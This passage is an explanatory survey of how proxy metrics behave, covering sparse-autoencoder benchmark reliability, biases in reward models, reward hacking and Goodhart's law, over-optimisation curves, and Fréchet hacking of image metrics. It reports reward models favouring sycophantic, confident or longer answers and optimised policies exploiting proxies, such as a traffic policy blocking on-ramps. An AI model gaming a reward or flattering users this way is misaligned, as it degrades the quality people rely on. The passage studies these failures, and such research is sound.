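Developers use these proxies to choose between autoencoder designs, often on the basis of small differences. SAEBench combines eight metrics for this purpose, and its creators used it to compare more than 200 autoencoders. Chanin, one of those creators, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), which examined six evaluations, including two that switch off selected latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading clue, such as gender when predicting profession, and tests whether switching off a few latents removes that reliance. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class without harming the others.

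To measure reliability, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder, using a different random seed each time. The last column of the table lists the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

| Metric | Noise as a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 0.016 |
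| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Newer version of sparse probing, one latent | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 23% | 0.083 |

The newer version of probing uses 113 datasets instead of 5. If the noise was similar in the random-baseline study, one run of standard probing on each autoencoder could not detect a gap of 0.03, but automated interpretability could. The fully trained autoencoder's lead in automated interpretability score, 0.90 against 0.87, may therefore be real.

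To test validity, Chanin used a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 known features. Many of them form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, paired their latents with true features, and used the average cosine between the pairs to measure quality. The table gives each proxy's rank correlation with this measure and, in brackets, the number of latents used in the test. The probing row covers tests for single features that the autoencoders had room to learn.

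| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 (1) | 0.76 (4) | 0.49 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | 0.46 (100) | 0.60 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing followed quality fairly well. With 16 latents, however, nearly every trained autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy, even though their quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP was unrelated to quality at its usual setting of 10 latents. SCR looks acceptable at that setting, but a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, both SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training continued. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP.

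The audit could not test automated interpretability or causal editing on artificial data, because both need real text or a real language model. The artificial data are also based on the superposition hypothesis, so good results on them would not show that a proxy works on models that represent information differently.

These findings weaken one of SAEBench's main conclusions. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, reconstructed slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight metrics, including SCR and TPP. In the SynthSAEBench test by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka had the lowest recovery of the four designs at both sparsity settings. Results on artificial data can't establish which design is best for real models, but the case for Matryoshka now depends mainly on the three other metrics on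 which it did best.

Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each set of training runs. The variants may be equally good, in which case a valid metric should not separate them. Either way, a developer who trained each variant once would probably have picked a winner by chance.

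### Interpretability and usefulness

Some researchers mainly want latents they can use to steer a model, by adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable autoencoders are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and these ratings gave a steering score from 0 to 2.

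The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298. Assuming no ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active latents and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the negative value could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the language model. The correlation with interpretability fell to −0.07, and they conclude that the link disappears among the most useful latents. But this is the correlation between interpretability and each autoencoder's percentage gain from the selection, not its steering score afterwards. An autoencoder that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains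 200%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100%, although it steers better both before and after. The earlier correlation of 0.298 is the better estimate of the relationship, and it is too weak to justify choosing an autoencoder for steering by its interpretability score alone.

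## Reward models and the features they reward besides quality

Reward models learn from choices between answers, but their scores also depend on features other than quality, partly because of how this training works.

### From choices to scores

A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which one a rater chooses. The rater may be a person or another language model. The reward model reads the prompt and one answer and returns a score r. To connect scores with choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

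P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a margin of 1.1 gives 75%, and a margin of 2.2 gives 90%. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising the average of

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

With a margin of 1.1, the loss is 0.29 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.39 if the rater chose the lower-scoring one. When three out of four raters choose the higher-scoring answer, a margin of 1.1 gives the lowest average loss.

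The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would not change the loss, so comparisons fix scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a computer program therefore doesn't show that the poem is better. Two systems' average scores are still comparable if both answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel.

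Comparisons also cannot separate quality from a feature that always accompanies it. Suppose that in every pair the chosen answer is one unit higher in quality and 100 words longer. One reward model might add 1.1 points per unit of quality, another might add 1.1 points per 100 words, and a third might add 0.55 points per unit of quality and 0.55 per 100 words. All three give the chosen answer a margin of 1.1, so they have the same loss. Only pairs with a different ratio of quality difference to length difference can distinguish them.

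### Types of reward model

Developers once used word-overlap metrics as rewards, and Gehrmann describes how models learned to write disfluent text that scored well. Metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem, and developers later used networks trained on preferences as reward models.

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after explaining its reasons. It may need only a prompt instead of special training. In a rubric-based reward, a judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, such as "states the correct dose", and a program combines the results. The list makes the standard explicit, but anything not on it adds nothing to the reward.

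ImageReward and PickScore are image reward models trained on people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so it still compares a text embedding with an image embedding.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss with an implicit reward:

r(answer) = β log [ P(answer) under the trained model / P(answer) under the original model ]

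Here β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. DPO uses the same loss as reward model training, so an analysis of how DPO learns from comparisons is also informative about reward models.

### Three gaps between quality and the score

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* groups verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as shortcuts that correlate with preference labels. But such features can enter the score at different points. Raters may prefer answers that aren't better, the dataset may misrepresent what raters prefer, and the reward model may learn something the data don't support.

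Reward models probably learn to reward agreement with the user mainly because raters prefer it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which raters and reward models favoured answers that matched the user's views, as well as answers with lists, bold text, links and emojis. A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would reward the same features, so fitting the ratings better would not fix the problem.

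In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models, four of them recent, favored answers that agreed with the user. They took knowledge and mathematics questions on which a model had scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by deleting one direction from the activations, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm.

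Confident tone is probably another feature that reward models reward besides quality. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The study didn't test the original raters, so its results don't show where the bias began.

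A preference dataset may misrepresent raters' preferences because of who judges the answers or what they see. UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, two open preference datasets, contain choices by language models, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain choices by people. A dataset of single comparisons also cannot record irritation that builds over many answers. Zamaraeva and colleagues found the phrase "rather than" about seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two annotators found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but each found an annoying use in about half of that year's papers. Preference raters and open reward models both favour the phrase. The researchers conjecture that a single comparison rewards such a phrase but misses how annoying it becomes with repetition.

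Length can enter at any of these points, but the clearest evidence concerns the fitted model. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that the longer answer was chosen 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites this result and adds that reward models trained on such data amplified the mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues attributed much of the measured gain from preference training to longer answers, and they reproduced most of that gain by training with a reward based on length alone. This finding concerns the models and evaluations of 2023, and developers have since tried to remove length bias from their data.

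### How an irrelevant feature gains weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed how models trained with DPO come to rely on "spurious" features, which don't determine quality. They model the score as a weighted sum of these features and the ones that do determine quality. They assume small margins, which makes the best weights easy to calculate.

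With one quality feature and one spurious feature, say length, their solution becomes short. Let q and l be the average differences in quality and length between chosen and rejected answers, and let c be the average product of the two differences. If both features are scaled so that their average squared difference is 1, and β is 1, the weights are

weight on quality = 2(q − cl) / (1 − c²)

weight on length = 2(l − cq) / (1 − c²)

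The table uses q = 0.4 and c = 0.5.

| Average extra length of chosen answers (l) | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.07 | −0.53 |

A reward model gives length a positive weight when the chosen answers are longer than their quality would predict. It gives length a negative weight when better answers tend to be longer but the chosen answers are, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. These weights depend only on averages over the whole distribution, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change them.

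Moya and colleagues conclude that either a difference in average length or a correlation between length and quality will generally make a reward model rely on length. The middle row is an exception. If raters respond only to quality, as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the reward model can observe every aspect of quality, then l equals cq under the same approximation and length gets no weight. Length bias therefore requires something besides a correlation with quality, such as raters who like long answers, a skewed selection of pairs, or a network that measures quality imperfectly and uses length to fill in what it misses. At least one of these conditions probably holds for real reward models.

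### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. Ties are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, and one answer in each pair is labeled the winner at random. If a model's scores for the two answers differ by 1.1, its average loss on the tie is 0.84, compared with 0.69 if the scores are equal. Training on ties therefore reduces the weight on whatever distinguishes the answers, but it doesn't penalize the weight on quality, because quality is the same in both.

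Suppose that one in five pairs in the top row of the table is a tie, and that the average squared difference in length is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. The weight on length then falls from 0.27 to 0.10, and the weight on quality rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

The researchers tested this on language models using invented hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but details such as lobby size and building age correlated with the better choice in the training data. The table gives the share of correct choices.

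| Test data | Ordinary training | Training with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Correlations suppressed | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

A validation study with the same correlations as the training data would not have distinguished the two models. The improvement on the other tests is large, but the model trained with ties oddly did better when the correlations were reversed than when they were suppressed. It may have learned to rely slightly on the correlated features in the opposite direction.

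Some ties affect training much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that the push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is how much higher the model scores one answer than the other before it trains on ties. A tie with a margin of 1.1 pushes about ten times as hard as one with a margin of 0.1, and a tie with equal scores has no effect. Some ties push in the wrong direction and increase reliance on spurious features. Calculating each tie's influence in full requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. A rule that needs less computation chooses the ties with the largest margins, regardless of sign.

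The researchers tested their rule for selecting ties by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on two tasks and then testing it with the spurious correlations reversed. One task was a version of the hotel task. In the other, the safer of two real answers was always preferred, and the researchers had inserted different numbers of an emoji into each. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 randomly chosen ties. The advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the total available.

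In both language-model tasks, the researchers knew which features were spurious and could alter them directly. Neither paper shows that the method works on ordinary preference data, where someone has to decide which answers are equally good. In comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, a reader asks what happens if developers can judge ties only by how good answers look on careful inspection. According to the reply, ties cannot improve a model beyond that judgement, though they can reduce its reliance on a more superficial impression. If careful raters still prefer flattering answers, they won't mark a flattering answer and a plain one of equal quality as a tie. Ties are therefore better suited to correcting faults in the data or the fitted model than faults in careful raters' preferences.

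### Reweighting existing comparisons

Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept the existing comparisons and changed how much each one counts. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset. They diagnosed its biases with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer has it in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones.

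To find which training pairs cause the bias, the researchers sampled many slight variations of the trained network's weights. They recorded each variation's loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. If variations that fit a particular pair unusually well also tend to do well on Hard comparisons, then giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss to a training pair expresses this relationship:

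susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers solved for weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrained the model, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in pairs whose weights came out negative. One version set a target for each of the three difficulty levels, and another set a target for each level in each of five subjects, making fifteen. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

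| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17. But accuracy rose on Hard by almost as much as it fell on Easy, and it fell slightly on Normal, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. On chat questions, accuracy was nearly the same on Easy (65.5%) and Hard (65.9%). It was higher on Normal (74.3%), which suggests that style still affected individual judgements, but no longer in a consistent direction.

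RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test. RewardBench 2 is a better check because it is a separate benchmark, but the researchers consulted it when they chose their settings. The version with fifteen targets lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points and reversed 18.1% of the raters' recorded choices.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but developers can reuse the weights. With three targets, the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

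### When length carries real information

On safe requests that a model should answer, the version with three targets reduced Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained. Length was informative in these pairs because a useful answer to a harmless question is nearly always longer than a refusal.

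Removing the influence of length altogether can make a score a worse measure of quality. Suppose a perfect score equals quality, Q, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length, L, and both have a variance of 1. Removing the score's correlation with length turns it into Q − 0.5L, which has a correlation of only 0.87 with quality. The corrected score also gives the longer of two equally good answers a lower score.

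Some recent reward models have a similar fault. Fein and colleagues generated correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, then had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but chose the correct one much more often after it was expanded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, which may be the cause. If curation equalises average length but better answers still tend to be longer, training gives length a negative weight, as in the bottom row of the table of weights. Neither research team tested this explanation.

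Scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, had a correlation of 0.27 with answer length on RewardBench 2, although Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalise verbosity. Both results can be true if longer answers on that benchmark tend to be better. A developer who saw only the positive correlation might add a length penalty and strengthen the model's bias against verbose answers.

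Fein and colleagues therefore require only that length make no difference to the score when correctness stays the same, so scores may still correlate with length overall. Ties set a similar standard, since their answers differ in length or style but have equal quality. To apply their standard, Fein and colleagues found the average difference in activations between long and concise correct solutions, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the gap between long and concise solutions in both the older model and the newer ones, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Mathematics suits this method because the researchers could lengthen a solution and check that it was still correct. In an essay or medical advice, added detail may improve the answer, so it is much harder to change the length while keeping quality fixed.

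## What happens when a proxy becomes the target of optimisation

Training a model to raise a proxy's score changes the model's outputs, so a correlation measured on the old outputs may not hold for the new ones.

Goodhart's law is the general name for this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply the term to cases in which people optimise a metric so far that going further is useless or harmful, and they distinguish four variants.

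| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains random error, so the top scorers owe part of their score to luck | The top-scoring of 100 translations is usually less good than its score suggests |
| Extremal | Optimisation leads to outputs unlike those on which people checked the metric | Answers improve with length up to 500 words, but the optimised model writes 5,000 |
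| Causal | The metric responds to a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it | Sharp photographs often carry an agency's watermark, but adding a watermark doesn't sharpen an image |
| Adversarial | Someone who wants a high score exploits the metric | A developer selects portraits with seat belts and bow ties to lower FID |

Regressional error alone usually makes optimisation less effective without making it harmful. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed,

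expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality 2 points above average, and one that scores 6 points above has an expected quality 3 points above. Under the other variants, quality can fall while the score rises.

### A definition of reward hacking

A policy is a model viewed as a distribution over the outputs it might produce, and the base policy is the one from which training starts. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the base policy's outputs. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy receives a lower true reward than the base policy.

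The first condition excludes proxies that nobody would have used, such as the negative of the true reward, which would also reduce quality if optimised. Under the second condition, a mediocre result that still beats the base policy doesn't count as hacking. Under an earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, almost every proxy was hackable, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward counted as unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the newer definition and describes it as less strict.

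*Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few autonomous cars. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimised policy blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so data from normal driving didn't show that average speed could rise while commutes got longer.

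The correlation at the start does offer some protection. If r is that correlation, and both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, then Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base. It is the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. When χ² is 1, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 has to rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. With a correlation of 0.9, a rise of 0.44 is enough. When χ² is 9, these thresholds triple. A stronger correlation lowers the threshold, but moving further from the base policy raises it unless the correlation is perfect.

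### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling. A developer generates n outputs for the same prompt, scores them with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the policy, researchers usually use the KL divergence:

KL = average, over the new policy's outputs, of log(new probability / old probability)

For best-of-n, the usual formula is

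KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 5.91. Keeping only outputs from the top 16% would also move the policy by about 1.84 nats.

The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

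OpenAI explains in a post that this calculation is exact only if no single output has a positive probability. Language models can return the same output more than once, so for them the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if a model always returns the same answer, the KL is 0 however many samples the developer draws, but the formula gives 5.91 for 1,000 samples.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

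Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

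The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly it fades. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). The gold score peaks there, at α²/(4β) above its starting value. At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

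| n | KL | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes early, and the exact value of n hardly matters near the peak. But the location of the peak is very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.125 doubles the best distance from 2 to 4, which corresponds to a KL of 16 nats and about 24 million samples.

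Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. More training data also gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

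Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so KL can't be used to compare the two methods. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead made the methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

The gold model made these experiments affordable, but it is also their main limitation. Real raters can prefer answers that only appear good, and an experiment that treats a model's score as the truth cannot measure this problem. The gold and proxy models also had the same basic architecture, so they may have shared errors that an independent judge would notice. Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a similar design, did not train directly on their "true" reward model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

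The constants describe GPT-3 models and won't carry over to current systems, but the shape of the curve has reappeared under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

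### Why the tail of the error matters

Two metrics can be equally useful under mild selection but behave very differently under strong selection. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The first metric adds independent normal error with the same standard deviation to every score. The second is exactly right for 999 outputs in 1,000 and inflates the score of the remaining one. The inflation varies so widely that, whenever a sample includes inflated scores, the output with the largest inflation is selected. The table gives the approximate average quality of the output that best-of-n selects.

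| n | Ordinary error in every score | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A validation study of 100 outputs would contain none of the inflated scores about 90% of the time. In those cases, it would show a perfect correlation for the second metric and about 0.71 for the first. The second metric is better for choosing among 100 outputs, but among 10,000 it selects outputs of only average quality.

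The second metric's error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why this matters. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Extreme values are so rare that a very high score most likely combines a fairly good output with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, one enormous error is more likely than two moderately large contributions, so the highest scores are almost no evidence of quality.

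*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for proxy scores whose error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit as the required score rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to what it was before selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a stronger effect, a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores, when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

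Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point from the reward, to keep the two close. This does not protect against heavy-tailed error in the reward. If the starting model's chance of an error above x is 1/x³, the trained model can raise its average score by at least 10 points by producing errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs gives at least the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points requires at least 50 nats.

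Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of the two to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the scores looked approximately normally distributed, though one set of results on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. This suggests that the error was also light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and newer reward models may behave differently.

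If reward models have light tails, the theorem seems to contradict the falling gold scores of 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the scores fell because the metric's error depends on quality. They give an example of a metric that fails under optimisation even though its error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. The metric scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but its scores for middling outputs are noisy. The highest scores come almost entirely from middling outputs, because only those can receive a large positive error. If the noise affected only poor outputs, strong selection would produce worse outputs than random choice.

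### Noise that improves FID

Image generators trained on the Fréchet distance show a similar failure, which Mingju Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD*. They kept the weights of the generator pMF-B fixed and learned a single noise pattern to add to every image, with the sole objective of lowering the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The noise alone improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it caused visible fine-grained artefacts.

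The failure also appeared in ordinary training of another generator, JiT-B, with FD-loss on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception distance fell by 29.4%, while the distance on CLIP features rose by 8.5%. The CLIP distance is also a proxy, so its rise doesn't prove that the images got worse, but it shows that the improvement no longer extended to a network outside the training objective.

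The paper proposing Adversarial Fréchet Distance (AdvFD) attributes the problem to the fixed feature network. The network misses the same features throughout training, so the generator can keep exploiting the same gap. AdvFD adds a feature network that changes during training. In one step, the generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distance between its images and real ones. In the other, the added network learns to increase that distance by finding features on which the two sets still differ. The objective also retains three fixed networks, SigLIP, MAE and Inception.

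The added network could increase the Fréchet distance just by making its features larger, since doubling every feature quadruples the distance. To prevent this, AdvFD continually rescales the features so that those of real images have a mean of about 0, a variance of about 1 and almost no correlation with each other. Without this rescaling, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

The table compares the method with FD-loss, which uses only the three fixed networks. FDr3 is calculated like FDr6, with real validation images scoring 1, but only on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks that neither method used as fixed targets.

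| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | FDr3, FD-loss | FDr3, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

FDr3 improves a lot for the JiT generators but only slightly for pMF. Extra computation does not explain the improvement, because training JiT-B with FD-loss for as long as AdvFD took worsened FID from 1.00 to 1.71 and FDr3 from 8.45 to 8.63. Adding the network but keeping it fixed also worsened both metrics, so the benefit came from letting the network change. However, these metrics are all distances in feature space, and the claim that the images look cleaner relies on the researchers' own comparison.

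Developers of reward models can follow the same principle by collecting new ratings of the current policy's outputs and training a new reward model on them. Leo Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a distance d into k equal rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers did not test these assumptions over several rounds. Retraining also doesn't change the losses from regressional error, because a new reward model still has random errors.

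### How far optimisation can go

Moderate optimisation of an imperfect proxy often improves the target property. OpenAI reports that people preferred answers significantly more often when each was chosen as the best of just 4. On tasks such as summarisation, its reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before true quality began to fall. FD-loss also produced images that people preferred to the original generators' images, despite the flaws in its feature networks.

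Laidlaw and colleagues compared optimising a proxy with and without a penalty for diverging from the base policy. One test used a chatbot, with a larger reward model as the true reward. In another, a policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Training | Chatbot | Insulin (thousands) |
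|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on actions and the situations they lead to | same as above | −47.6 |

For the chatbot, optimising the same proxy caused a large loss without a penalty but a gain with one. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for preferring χ². The results are also somewhat optimistic because each row reports the best penalty strength, which a developer who can't observe the true reward wouldn't know.

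The insulin test shows that the choice of distance measure matters. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in each action, but the patients' glucose levels can drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone prevented the disaster but produced no improvement. Optimising the proxy helped patients only when the penalty included their condition.

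Leo Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given KL, and that its effect resembled stopping early. This is compatible with the chatbot result, because a penalty can prevent a policy from going past the peak without raising the peak. Raising the peak requires a better proxy, such as a larger reward model, one trained on more comparisons, or one that developers update as the policy changes.

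Developers can't tell from the proxy's score when quality peaks, because the score keeps rising after quality has started to fall. They can save copies of the model during training, have people rate outputs from each, and keep the copy with the best ratings. In the invented best-of-n example, any n between 16 and 1,000 gives at least 90% of the maximum gain, so even a rough estimate of the peak would be useful.

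## Checking a metric against human judgements

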